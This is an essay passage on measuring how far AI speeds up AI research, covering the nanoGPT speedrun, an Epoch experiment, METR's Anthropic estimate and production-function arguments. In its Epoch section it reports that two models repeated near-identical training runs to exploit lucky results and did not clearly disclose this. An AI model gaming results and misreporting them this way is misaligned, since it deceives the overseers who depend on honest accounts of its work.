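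The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, is a public source that partly shows how much work new methods took to invent. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the contest's list of records as an account of cumulative human effort. One entry, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. If contestants also logged their hours and failed attempts, the contest would provide data on both research effort and the resulting progress for one small problem.

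### Asking models to invent a method

Another kind of experiment fixes the research budget and varies who does the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

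Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models deliberately exploited the winner's curse by repeating nearly identical training runs to benefit from lucky results, and neither explained this clearly in its write-up.

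The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still did not fully match its results. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

The experimenters know both the computing budget and the size of the gain a person achieved, two things that are usually uncertain. But the comparison is harsher on AI than it looks, because SDPO is a published success and people who tried other ideas and failed are left out. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Giving several human teams the same task and budget would show how often they succeed, and repeating the test with other inventions would show whether this one was unusually hard.

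### Whether AI has sped up AI research

AI can speed up researchers even if it can't replace them, so the poor results of that test don't show how much it already helps. The leading laboratories have reported very different effects.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

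AI may have contributed even though the rate was steady. If gains get harder as efficiency rises, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may have supplied some of it. The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also linked it to a faster release schedule, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that capabilities are growing faster.

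METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Like any claim of acceleration on an index, this one depends on the choice of capability scale.

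METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

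If AI did double the pace, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress combines better methods with more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and accounts for between a third and a half of normal progress, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not account for the whole speed-up. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, she suggests that the current increase in labour may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an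 increase of about 12 times.

Her calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the table above, even unlimited extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI assistance alone could not have produced a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods. If METR's estimate is right and computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, the most pessimistic views about computing bottlenecks must be wrong.

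But computing power for experiments may well have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more of it. That computing power is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. In his formula, the pace of progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5. If computing power for experiments rises in step with labour, both need only double, and the extra labour alone would have raised the pace by 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

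Whether that conclusion is right depends partly on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it more useful, then neither increase would have happened without AI. But Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is the relevant one for predicting what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve AI assistance, is that Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale reasoning training. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. METR thinks that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of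 what remains.

These two explanations fit the past year's scores about equally well, but they lead to different predictions. If reasoning training produced a single gain, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady pace. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other laboratories with equally good assistants should speed up too. DeepMind's steady index counts somewhat against a general effect, though its researchers may have used AI differently or had less spare computing power for experiments. A more direct test would give randomly chosen teams at one laboratory different levels of AI assistance and the same computing budget, and measure how much each team improved a model's efficiency. Counting lines of code would not be enough. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code per day by mid-2026, but the company's *When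 AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### Using past returns to predict future ones

Even a precise estimate of r would describe only the period the data cover. Using it to predict further progress requires assuming that gains will keep getting harder to achieve at the same rate, that research will use a similar mix of inputs, and that AI researchers will contribute in the same way as human ones.

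A new method could make the first assumption false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Efficiency ordinarily improves 2.1-fold a year, so a tenfold gain is about three years of progress. A new approach may also make more easy improvements available, so that the next doubling takes less work than the last. A forecaster who fitted the production function to earlier data could not have predicted either effect.

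The mix of inputs could change if one of them becomes scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers shortages of human labour and of computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. Any of these could weaken the effect of better AI on further research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that some bottlenecks may be unknown because they aren't slowing anyone down yet. If laboratories have always had more of some input than they needed, past data can't show how much a shortage would slow them down.

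Automation would also make it important to know λ and β separately, because pairs with the same r can imply very different speeds once AI systems do the research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and growth under full automation is proportional to A^0.5, so the pace doubles each time efficiency quadruples. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is also 2, but growth is proportional to A^0.25, so efficiency must rise 16-fold before the pace doubles.

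Partial automation adds another unknown. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology can both let the same chips supply more AI research and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. To see how much the second effect could matter, suppose a project's steps must be done one after another, and AI does its steps almost instantly. If people still have to do steps that made up half of the original working time, the project can go at most twice as fast. If their share falls to 10%, it can go up to ten times as fast, and at 1%, up to a hundred times.

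Data from years when people did every step cannot show how quickly this share will fall. Laboratories could track the share directly by recording how long people spend on each stage of a project, from choosing the question to checking the result, and repeating the measurement with each new generation of models.
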